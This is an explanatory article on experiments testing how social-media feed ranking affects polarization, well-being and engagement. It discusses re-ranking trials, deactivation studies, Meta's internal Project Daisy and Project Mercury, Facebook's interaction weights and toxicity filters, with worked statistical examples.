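The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Accounts of how the feed worked differ. It only reduced the visibility of the loudest accounts, without judging content, according to Kellogg Insight, but Northwestern's account adds that the design also made toxic posts less likely to appear. If it did, the drop in toxicity is less impressive, because some of it was a direct result of that design choice. The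 enjoyment result doesn't have this problem, but Bluesky's users lean left and may have had unusual reasons to want a quieter feed after that election.

### How many people it takes to find a small effect

Suppose researchers randomly split people into two equal groups, change one group's feed and survey everyone once at the end. They want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent threshold. Each group then needs about:

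people per group = 15.7 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection.

| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 |

Halving the effect a trial is meant to detect quadruples the number of people needed. To detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, the trial would need nearly 35,000 people in total, far more than took part in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

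The Challenge could detect such a small effect because it surveyed the same people before and after. Someone who strongly disliked Republicans in August probably still did in January, and looking at changes removes lasting differences between people. If the correlation between the two surveys is 0.9, for example, the variance of the changes is only a fifth of the variance of the answers (2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2). Each group then needs about 3,500 people instead of 17,400.

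Even so, the Challenge's estimate of 0.027, with a standard error of 0.012, is near the limit of what the trial could detect. If the true effect is 0.027, a second trial of the same size would find a significant result only about 60 percent of the time, so one failed replication would not show that the first result was wrong.

Small trials that find a statistically significant effect tend to exaggerate it. The standard error in Piccardi and colleagues' trial was about 1 degree, so only an estimate of at least about 2 degrees could be significant. If the true effect were 1 degree, any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least about twice the true size. The trial's estimate of 2.1 degrees may be correct, but a larger trial would be more likely to find a smaller effect than a bigger one.

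Testing many outcomes also raises the risk of false positives. The Challenge named ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankers affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40 percent chance that at least one looked significant at the 0.05 level (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005 for each outcome. The result for user experience meets that threshold, with a p-value of about 0.002, but the result for polarization, at roughly 0.02, does not. By that standard, the trial gives stronger evidence that the rankers worsened people's experience than that they reduced polarization.

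A strict correction may be too harsh here, because reducing polarization was the main goal and the researchers had predicted the direction. They also point out that the estimates for all five rankers were in that direction. But all five were compared with the same control group, so if that group happened to become more polarized by chance, every ranker would appear to reduce polarization.

### Phones, dropouts and creators

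The Challenge's extension worked only in Chrome on a computer. Participants used the three sites that way for an average of about 8.5 minutes a day, but more than half said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media, so most of what they saw was outside the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only through its website, and those participants had the feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day. This greater exposure could explain why their trial, though shorter, found an effect at least as large.

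Many people also dropped out of the Challenge:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Kept it for at least a week and completed a survey | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey before the election | 5,700 |
| Answered the final survey | 3,739 |

The final survey reached 22 percent of those who had installed the extension. The team attributes some of the early dropout to confusion about when participants would get their $5 per survey. People who stay for months may be more patient, or more in need of the money, than typical users, so a ranker might affect them differently.

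Dropout would also bias the comparison if the rankers caused it. If the angriest partisans found a bridging feed irritating and removed the extension, while equally angry people in the control group stayed, the treated group would look less polarized even though nobody had changed their mind. Stray and colleagues found that people completed surveys at nearly the same rate in every group, and that measured traits predicted completion equally well in the treated and control groups. A large bias is therefore unlikely, but even a small one would matter for an effect of 0.03 standard deviations.

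None of these trials could show how creators would respond to re-ranking. A commentator with a million followers loses almost no audience if a few thousand people see fewer of their insults, so the commentator has no reason to change. If X applied the same ranker to everyone, the commentator might write more politely or learn to phrase insults so that the classifier missed them. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, partly because people who become less polarized also share less polarizing material. This is plausible but untested, and the benefit could shrink if creators learned to evade the classifier.

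### Why the results differ

The trials differed in how narrowly they targeted hostility between parties. Removing reshares or reducing like-minded content changes thousands of posts, most of them unrelated to that hostility. On Facebook, posts linking to political news made up only 3.9 percent of what American adults saw during the 2020 study. In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, 32 percent of posts were about politics or social issues, and the extension targeted the hostile ones.

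Even on X, switching to a chronological feed removes only the hostility that the ranking adds, which Milli and colleagues estimate at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent, including posts that a chronological feed would also have shown. Their experiment therefore tests the effect of hostile posts on people more directly, which may be why it found an effect on polarization when trials of chronological feeds have not.

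The slant of content may matter less than its hostility. Besides Meta's experiment with like-minded sources, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports three experiments that gave people slanted or balanced video recommendations about gun policy and the minimum wage. The slant had little effect on polarization, as the title indicates.

Another explanation for Meta's null results, proposed by Gauthier and colleagues, is that turning a ranking off can't undo years of following the accounts it promoted. This could explain why opinions on political issues did not change. It is less convincing for affective polarization, because their own trial found no change in affective polarization even when people switched the ranking on.

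The results also conflict less than they appear to. A trial that splits 23,000 people evenly and surveys them once can reliably detect only effects of about 0.037 standard deviations or more. Meta's researchers also had earlier surveys for comparison, which makes estimates more precise, but they weighted the answers to represent all users, which usually makes them less precise. An effect as small as the one the Challenge found may therefore have gone undetected in 2020.

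### Do such small effects matter?

Stray and colleagues point out that the gap between Americans' feelings about the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so a reduction of 1.5 degrees reverses two and a half years of growth. This comparison makes the effect sound large because the yearly increase is small. The gap would shrink only from about 40 degrees to 39, and most partisans would feel much as they did before.

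One-off exercises such as a quiz or a conversation have a larger immediate effect on polarization than re-ranking does, reducing it by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the reduction fades. A ranking change can reach every user and continue indefinitely, but the trials haven't shown that its benefit grows over time. Its effect was still small at the Challenge's final survey, after participants had used the altered feeds for three or four months.

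Gauthier told PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026) that the shifts in opinion in the X trial were small by the usual conventions but emerged after just seven weeks, whereas people have used ranked feeds for years. An effect that is small in standard deviations can also involve many people. The shift of 0.12 standard deviations in views on Ukraine included a rise of 7.4 percentage points in the share of people with a negative view of President Volodymyr Zelensky, or about one person in fourteen.

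It is harder to say how much a change of a degree or two in warmth matters. One concern is that affective polarization may weaken support for democratic rules or lead to violence, but Stray and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about this. Their trial found less polarization but no change in support for violence. It also found that general trust in other people rose slightly, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

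A company deciding whether to adopt such a ranker would also have to consider the worse user experience. The ranker called "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" looks like the best candidate, since it reduced polarization, increased time on X and had no significant effect on user experience. But the trial was too small to show that it works better than the other four.

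## Experiments that withhold a feature or the whole product

The re-ranking trials changed only the order of a feed. A company can also withhold a feature from some of its users for months. Outside researchers can't change the app, but they can pay people to stop using it. Researchers have found effects on how people feel with both designs, though the recommendation system is only one possible cause.

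### What each design compares

A holdout group goes without a feature for months while everyone else has it. An ordinary product test makes the same comparison for a week or two, which is often too short. People may try a new button just because it is new, and lost sleep may take weeks to affect someone's mood. A long holdout lets the novelty wear off and gives slow effects time to appear.

A holdout group, made up of users who don't receive any changes, can reveal the combined effect of many small changes. Suppose a company makes 20 changes to an app in six months, and each makes users lonelier by 0.01 standard deviations. A test of one change with 8,500 people in each group has a margin of error of 0.03, so 20 such tests would probably miss every effect. A holdout group of the same size would reveal the total, which is 0.20 if the effects add up, but not which change did the most harm.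 Instagram's BEEF survey used a holdout group in this way, and some reformers want platforms to publish such comparisons.

In a deactivation trial, researchers pay a random group of users to leave a platform for a while and compare them with users who stay. This measures the effect of the whole product on people willing to give it up at the price offered. A man who deactivates Facebook loses his friends' messages as well as the ranked feed, and gains an hour a day, so if he feels better, the ranking may not be the reason.

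These experiments isolate the effect of ranking only if researchers withhold ranking itself, as Twitter did when it kept 1 percent of users on a chronological feed. A trial could separate the effect of ranking from that of the rest of the product by giving one group the usual feed, another a chronological feed and a third no account. If the groups' average life satisfaction were 6.0, 6.1 and 6.3 out of 10, respectively, switching to a chronological feed would account for 0.1 of the 0.3-point gain from leaving the platform.

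### Hiding the like counts

In late 2019, Instagram and Facebook were testing Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on a post from everyone except its author. Meta hoped to relieve teenagers' anxiety about likes and reduce negative social comparison. It also wanted to improve its reputation, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a Harvard working paper based on documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed.

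Instagram surveyed about 3,000 users in each condition. Negative comparison was 0.10 points lower on a five-point scale among people who had like counts hidden, and 0.24 points lower among teenage girls in that group. A drop of 0.10 is equivalent to one person in ten moving down one point while everyone else stays the same.

If the answers had a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error for the whole sample would be about 0.05, so chance would be unlikely to explain the overall result. The result for girls is less precise. With 300 girls in each condition, for example, the margin would be 0.16, and the true effect could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.40.

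Project Daisy changed how Instagram displayed posts, not how it chose them. Its result therefore suggests that an app can make people feel worse by showing like counts, regardless of how it ranks posts. The test may still have affected ranking indirectly, because people used the app differently without the counts, and Instagram ranks posts based on how people use it.

The feature had a commercial cost, which the Harvard paper reports with margins of error.

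| Change when Meta hid like counts | Instagram | Facebook (tested only in Australia) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (± 0.9) | −0.2% (± 2.3) |
| Ad clicks | −0.9% (± 0.3) | −0.4% (± 0.3) |
| Ads shown in the feed | −0.1% (± 0.2) | −0.3% (± 0.3) |

The revenue figure for Facebook is too imprecise to rule out a loss of more than 2 percent. Users also lost information they found useful. One told Instagram's researchers that he would normally scroll past a meme but might stop to read it if it had a hundred thousand likes.

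Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram, calling it "a judgment call", and recommended dropping it on Facebook because it had little effect on users' concerns there. Teenagers on Facebook had responded much like teenagers on Instagram, but they made up only about 5 percent of Facebook's users, so their benefit barely affected the average. In April 2020, Facebook (2020) published research on social comparison that suggested reducing the focus on feedback counts on other people's posts, which is what Daisy did.

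Instagram launched the feature in May 2021 as a setting that users had to turn on, so the test result is a poor estimate of the launched product's effect. If one girl in ten turned the setting on and benefited as much as the girls in the test, the average improvement among all girls would be 0.024 points instead of 0.24.

In August 2026, Meta agreed in a settlement with US states to hide likes and reactions from teenagers by default, on both their own and other people's posts (The Star, *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement*, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group, notes that teenagers will also be able to choose a chronological feed. Meta will phase in the changes. If it did so in a random order, the teenagers still waiting would serve as a temporary holdout group.

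### Paying people to leave

The best-known deactivation trial is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and paid a random group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This group reported greater life satisfaction and spent more time with their families, though most went back to Facebook afterwards (Space Daily, *When economists paid about 2,800 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts*, 2026).

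Well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. An index of political polarization, which included opinions on policy and exposure to slanted news, fell by 0.16 standard deviations, but people who had left the platform also knew less about the news. The change in affective polarization alone was small enough to be due to chance.

A much larger trial, part of Meta's project with outside academics, followed before the 2020 election. It involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, according to Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025). More than a quarter of them deactivated for six weeks. The control group deactivated for only the first week, so the trial compared people who had been away for six weeks with people who had been back for five. If a week away has lasting benefits, this comparison understates the effect of leaving.

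An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and by 0.04 for those who left Instagram. Exploratory results suggested that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. Project Daisy had likewise helped girls more than other users. But these subgroup results may be due to chance, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

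Leaving Facebook for six weeks during the 2020 election had close to zero effect on affective polarization, which is how people feel about the other party. This helps explain why Meta's chronological feed, tested during the same election, had no detectable effect on it either. Changing the order of posts is unlikely to shift these feelings if leaving altogether doesn't. But people who quit also lose contact with likable people on the other side, and that loss could cancel out the benefit of seeing fewer insults.

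### Project Mercury

Meta also planned its own deactivation trial, called Project Mercury. Outsiders know about it mainly from Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. The lawyers who wrote it chose which documents to quote, and they wanted to show that Meta hid evidence of harm.

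According to the brief, Meta designed a study in late 2019 with Nielsen, a market research firm. Randomly chosen people would stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and researchers would combine surveys with Meta's logs and data from participants' phones. Staff called the design "of much higher quality" than outside research.

Before the main trial, Meta ran a pilot in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The slides with these results date from September 2020, which probably explains why The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) dates Mercury to 2020 while other accounts date it to 2019. The findings come from the week-long pilot, though some accounts also describe a month-long experiment.

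Meta then stopped the project and internally blamed the results on the "existing media narrative" about Facebook. Nick Clegg, who ran its public policy, asked whether that could explain the whole effect. One staff member wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another worried that keeping bad results quiet would make Meta look like a tobacco company.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone has since written, in a post quoted in Morris's *Allegations against Meta*, that the pilot found that "people who believed using Facebook was bad for them felt better" after stopping. Stone said this matched public deactivation studies but showed nothing about the actual effect of using Facebook. According to LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), he said Meta ended the work because the pilot showed that the study's methods failed to overcome expectation effects, as they were designed to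 do.

Expectation effects are a problem for every deactivation trial that asks people about their mood, because researchers can't give anyone a placebo for quitting a platform such as Facebook. Someone who has read for years that social media causes anxiety may report less anxiety after a week off because they expect to feel less.

But Stone's description of the results fits another explanation equally well. Users who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better without it because they expect to, or because it really was bad for them and they had noticed. If the pilot assigned people at random, as Meta planned, it can show that quitting changed what people reported, but not why.

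Researchers could narrow down the explanation by measuring outcomes that depend less on opinion. If phone records showed that people who quit put their phones away an hour earlier at night, expectations about mood would be a less convincing explanation. Researchers could also ask a comparison group to give up something else that people consider unhealthy, such as online games. The drop in social comparison is less informative than it sounds, because people who don't see their friends' holiday photos have fewer chances to compare themselves with others.

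The brief doesn't give the pilot's number of participants or the size of its effects, so nobody can say whether Mercury found more than the academic trials did. The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to the US Senate in December 2020. The company answered no when senators asked whether it could determine if greater use among teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety. A pilot that showed effects in adults would not have answered that question, so the accusation depends partly on who took part in the pilot and on Meta's other research.

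### Ferguson and his critics

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health* (2024), a meta-analysis by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, pooled 27 experiments. The average benefit to mental health of using less social media was 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically different from zero. Ferguson concluded that the experiments did not support claims of harm.

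His critics object that he averaged very short experiments with longer ones. Some lasted only a day or a few days, and people who have just given up a habit may feel restless or cut off. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalyzed his data and split the trials by length. People felt worse in trials shorter than a week and better in trials that lasted a week or more.

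Averaging can hide such a difference. If trials with an effect of +0.17 get three-quarters of the weight and trials with an effect of −0.17 get the rest, the average is 0.085, close to Ferguson's figure. The critics' explanation makes sense, but they chose the cutoff for dividing the trials after the results were available, which can make chance variation look like a pattern.

*Mountains of Evidence*, a post on Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, also argues that Ferguson's data show larger effects when the analysis focuses on the outcomes that matter most, such as depression and anxiety. The post cites another meta-analysis, by Burnell and colleagues (2025), which found that sustained reductions in use had an average benefit of about 0.22 standard deviations. A third, by Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues (2025), pooled ten trials of complete abstinence and found no significant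 effect on mood or life satisfaction.

The last column of the table shows where a person who started at the median would end up, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Evidence | Effect (standard deviations) | New percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook trial, 2018 | +0.09 | 54th |
| Facebook trial, 2020 | +0.06 | 52nd |
| Instagram trial, 2020 | +0.04 | 52nd |
| Ferguson, all experiments | +0.09* | 54th |
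| Thrul and colleagues, under a week | −0.17 | 43rd |
| Thrul and colleagues, a week or more | +0.17 | 57th |
| Burnell and colleagues | +0.22 | 59th |

*Could be due to chance.

The largest trials found the smallest benefits. One reason may be that small trials are more likely to be published when they happen to find a large effect, which inflates the average in a meta-analysis. Many small trials also recruit students and have them cut back on several apps at once, while the 2020 trial had adults of all ages give up one app, and they could switch to another. Giving up all similar apps could therefore bring a larger benefit than the 0.04 from giving up Instagram alone.

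After Babel compares the 0.22 with the increase in depression associated with childhood maltreatment, which is about the same size in standard deviations. The comparison is weak because the maltreatment figure estimates long-term risk, whereas the trials mostly record how people who know they have quit describe their mood after a few weeks.

Even if the critics are right about the size of the effect, the trials measure what happens when people use social media less and provide little evidence about whether a different feed would help. If people slept an extra hour after quitting TikTok, for example, that would count as a benefit of quitting even if nothing were wrong with how TikTok ranks videos.

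### When everyone leaves

A deactivation trial measures the effect of quitting a product alone, and a holdout group measures the effect of lacking a feature that everyone around its members still has. A teenager who quits Instagram alone may miss the plans her friends make there, but if the whole class quit, her friends would have to make plans somewhere else. In a test that hid like counts from only a few users, a girl would know that most of her friends could still see how few likes her photo got.

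Meta has seen the same problem in its commercial tests. In its antitrust case against the company, the FTC, a US regulator, quoted a 2018 Meta presentation about showing more ads in the feed. Randomized tests had underestimated how much the ads would reduce engagement, because of a "network effect". If extra ads lead one person to post less, their friends have less to read and may also use the feed less. In a small test, most of those friends are outside the treated group, so the result doesn't include their lost engagement.

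In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues compared how students valued leaving a platform alone with how they valued leaving it together. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed. They then asked how much the students would accept, or pay, to have everyone at their university deactivate, including themselves. The students knew the researchers might carry out their choices, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

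| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |

Economists usually treat the first row as a product's value to its users, and by that measure both apps make students better off. The second row suggests that the average user would prefer a campus without the apps. Adding the two TikTok figures shows that being off the app together is worth $87 more to the average user than being off it alone. Much of the payment users require to quit alone therefore compensates them for missing out on what everyone else is doing.

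These answers measure preferences rather than mental health. College students may also depend on a shared app more than older people do. Nor do the answers show that ranking is the problem, since a student might want TikTok gone because of its recommendations or because everyone at dinner is looking at a phone.

Trials of people who quit alone may therefore understate the benefit of everyone quitting. They could also overstate it, because someone who leaves Facebook alone can still hear about a party from a friend who stayed, which can't happen if everyone leaves.

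Facebook opened to American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, which provides some evidence about its effects on whole groups. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that already had the site with students at colleges that didn't, and found that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed until September 2006, so ranking probably explains little of this effect.

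Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 is a test of what happens when a whole age group has to leave at once. Nowak (2026) writes in *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* that the ban came without clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents. The ban may not settle whether they do, because the government didn't choose at random which children would lose access. Researchers can compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, but the two groups share friends and classrooms, and some of the younger children will find a way around the ban.

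A better test would randomly assign whole schools. Suppose 40 schools with 100 students each take part, and students in half of the schools agree to leave social media together. Students at the same school tend to resemble each other, and if the correlation between them is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about 3. The 4,000 students then provide only as much information as about 1,340 independent ones, and a single survey at the end could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.15 standard deviations. The large trials found much smaller effects for people who left alone, so the experiment would be worth running mainly if leaving together has a much larger effect.

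## What happens when a platform ranks by a harm measure

Trials in which people give up an app show the effect of removing it. A company that wants to keep its feed can instead use a harm measure to help decide what the feed shows or which changes to launch.

### Penalties, caps and guardrails

A penalty subtracts predicted harm from a post's score:

score = predicted engagement − λ × predicted harm

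λ (lambda) is how much engagement the company will give up to avoid one unit of predicted harm. Suppose post A has a predicted engagement of 0.30 and a predicted harm of 0.6, while post B has 0.25 and 0.1.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.245 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | Tie |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.23 | B |

Post A is ahead by 0.05 on engagement and worse by 0.5 on harm, so the order flips once λ passes 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1. Someone at the company has to choose λ, just as someone chooses the weights on likes and replies.

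Facebook has also penalized problematic posts by multiplying their scores by one half. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that the average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 one of the company's data scientists found a few posts with scores as high as a billion. A post with a score that high would still be at the top of the feed after its score was halved.

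A cap limits how much of something each user sees, for example to two dieting videos in every 20. A penalty can't guarantee this. If all the candidates for a teenager's feed are dieting videos with the same predicted harm, the penalty lowers every score equally and she still sees 20 of them. A cap would force the system to look for other videos.

With a guardrail, a company tests a product change on some users and doesn't launch it if a chosen measure worsens by more than a set amount. Suppose the limit is a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the share of users who report negative comparison, and a test finds a rise of 0.2 with a margin of error of 0.6. The true rise could be 0.8. The company will launch the change if its rule blocks only statistically significant rises, but must run a larger test first if the rule requires evidence that the rise is below 0.5.

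### Facebook's points for "meaningful" interactions

Facebook's best-known attempt to rank by something better than clicks began with a measure of benefit. In January 2018, the company announced that the News Feed would favor posts that start conversations and "meaningful interactions between people" (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Mark Zuckerberg said the change would improve users' well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cites internal documents showing that the company was also worried that people were commenting, liking and resharing less.

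The new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), gave points to each interaction. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz reports the point values for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment with at least five different words counted as significant and was worth 30 points before this adjustment. "You people make me sick" would earn 9 points from a stranger (30 × 0.3), while a like from a close friend would earn 1 if it kept its full value.

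The company had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. But Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out that the documents don't mention asking about the content of posts or comments. MSI measured how much people interacted and how well they knew each other, but not whether the interaction was pleasant.

MSI slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were now doing best. A list mocking things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative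 comments got more clicks, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

Political parties also adapted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 percent. Parties and publishers had an interest in blaming Facebook, so their accounts are weak evidence by themselves. Using Italian and American surveys, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) found in *Ranking for Engagement* that people who got political information online, particularly from Facebook, became more extreme and more hostile to the other side after the change, compared with people who didn't. This supports the complaints, but anything else that affected internet users at about the same time could have produced the same pattern. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

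One part of the formula boosted posts likely to draw comments or shares further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Staff wanted to extend it to other subjects. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI to make its feed better for people, but a drop in MSI could now block a change meant to reduce harm.

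### The price of an angry face

Facebook's formula also rewarded anger directly. From 2017, each reaction emoji, including the angry face, counted as much as five likes. The company reduced the weight to four likes in 2018. The next year, its data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, but managers made a last-minute decision to drop a plan to weight emojis differently. In 2020 the company cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, and that September it set the angry face to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

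Users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and Facebook's data scientists found no change in how active they were. Part of the reason is that users clicked the angry face only 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have earned posts only about 3 percent as many points as likes did, but they were concentrated on the posts that worried the company.

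The angry face was also hard to interpret, because a user might be angry at a post or at the injustice it described. Zuckerberg had once encouraged people to use it to show dislike, although the algorithm would respond by showing them more of the same. Staff considered more than evidence about harm when choosing the new weight. Metz quotes a document in which they consulted the communications team about whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

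### Demoting posts that were "bad for the world"

In 2020, Facebook tested a ranking penalty based on users' judgments. The company asked people whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with large audiences were more likely to be judged bad. It trained a model to predict which posts people would judge bad and moved the worst ones down the feed. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that people saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often.

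The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in the feed, but the number of visits and the time people spent no longer fell, and Facebook approved this version. In the example with posts A and B, this is like lowering λ from 0.2 to 0.05, which puts A back on top.

Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne said the company never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. But the team wrote in its own summary that the results were good apart from the drop in visits, which "motivated us to try a different approach".

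The drop in visits doesn't show whether users were worse off. Some may have visited less because they found the feed duller, and others because they had fewer arguments to check on.

### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested the trade-off without a platform's help. In summer 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. After two weeks of recording what everyone saw, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of the participants, chosen at random. It hid any text with a toxicity score above 0.3, which means about three in ten raters would call it toxic. This removed 7 percent of what the treated group would have seen and lowered the average toxicity score by 73 percent.

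| Outcome over six weeks | Effect of hiding toxic content |
|---|---|
| Index of engagement on all three platforms | −0.054 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day (−9.2%) |
| Ads seen on Facebook | −2.3 a day (−27%) |
| Ads seen on Twitter | −0.5 a day (−6%) |
| Time on 38 other websites | +1.8 minutes a day (+22%) |
| Toxicity of what participants wrote on Facebook | −30% |
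| Toxicity of what participants wrote on Twitter | −25% |

People who spend less time on a feed may be better off, although economists often infer that people who use a product less are getting less out of it. For example, a man who hates seeing insults but can't resist reading the replies will spend less time on Facebook when the insults disappear, and may be happier.

The researchers tested this reasoning in a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing extra for it. When asked how much money they would want for reading similar posts later, people seemed to want more for a hateful post than a neutral one, though the evidence was weak. Swearing made no difference to the amount, and people found the post with swearing more entertaining than a similar clean one. A single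 toxicity score therefore groups posts that readers may want to avoid with posts they enjoy.

A company has a clearer incentive not to hide toxic content, because if it acted alone it would pay the full cost and get only part of the benefit. At Facebook's 2022 ad prices of $6.72 per thousand views, losing 2.3 views a day for six weeks costs about 65 cents per user. Some of the lost time went to competitors such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. Participants also wrote posts that were less toxic, which benefits their readers but earns the company nothing directly.

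Germano and colleagues propose taxing platforms for each like or share. In their mathematical model, people with extreme views are the most likely to like and share posts. Giving those actions more weight in the ranking raises engagement but also moves extreme and less accurate news higher. The tax makes likes and shares less profitable, so the platform gives them less weight.

Other experiments suggest that the trade-off is not inevitable. Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report two trials on Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users, in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*. The first filter hid a comment only after someone had reported it, and cut views of offensive comments by 12 percent. The second scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and cut views of offensive posts by 95 percent. Neither filter had a significant effect on how often people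 visited, how much they read or what they posted.

Grüning and Katsaros conclude that filtering may be a low-risk choice for platforms. But the second filter hid only content with a toxicity score of 0.7 or more, which is rare on Nextdoor. In the control group, about one in 1,700 post views was of an offensive post. Hiding 95 percent of so few posts changes a feed far less than hiding 7 percent of everything, so the result is weak evidence about how much platforms would lose with a stricter filter. The effect can also differ between platforms. Stray and colleagues' re-ranked feeds increased time spent on X and reduced it on Facebook.

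### A guaranteed limit on unwanted videos

A company using a penalty can't know in advance how much harmful content will remain in the feed. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) describe a method that starts from a limit on that amount, such as 2 percent, and works backwards. They count a video as unwanted if the user reports it or clicks "do not recommend".

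The system recommends only videos whose scores are above some cutoff. To choose the cutoff, researchers take past data that the model wasn't trained on and calculate what share of the recommended videos users would have flagged at each possible cutoff. They then choose the lowest cutoff that satisfies this condition:

n ÷ (n + 1) × average flagged share + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ limit

Here n is the number of past examples, such as one list of recommendations for each of n users. With 999 lists and a limit of 2 percent, the average flagged share in the past data must be no more than 1.9 percent. With 99 lists it must be no more than 1.0 percent, because a smaller sample needs a larger safety margin. The method, called conformal risk control, works with any ranking model. It requires that future users resemble those in the past data, and that raising the cutoff never increases the flagged share.

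A high cutoff can leave too few videos to fill the screen. De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with videos the user has already seen and didn't flag. They tested this on data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, where users occasionally flagged a video only on the second viewing. When the system could reuse any unflagged video, it therefore exceeded the limit. It stayed within the limit when it reused only videos the user had watched the first time rather than skipped immediately. Stricter limits made the recommendations less relevant, and a limit of zero meant removing or replacing every recommendation.

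The guarantee applies to the average user. Like a low prevalence figure, it can hold while a few people's feeds are full of unwanted videos. It also covers only what people flag. The study excluded the Kuaishou users who flagged nothing in a month, about 71 percent of the total, and most of the rest flagged at most one video in 1,000. A teenager who wants dieting videos may never flag one, and the method would then count her feed as perfectly safe.

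### When tastes shift with exposure

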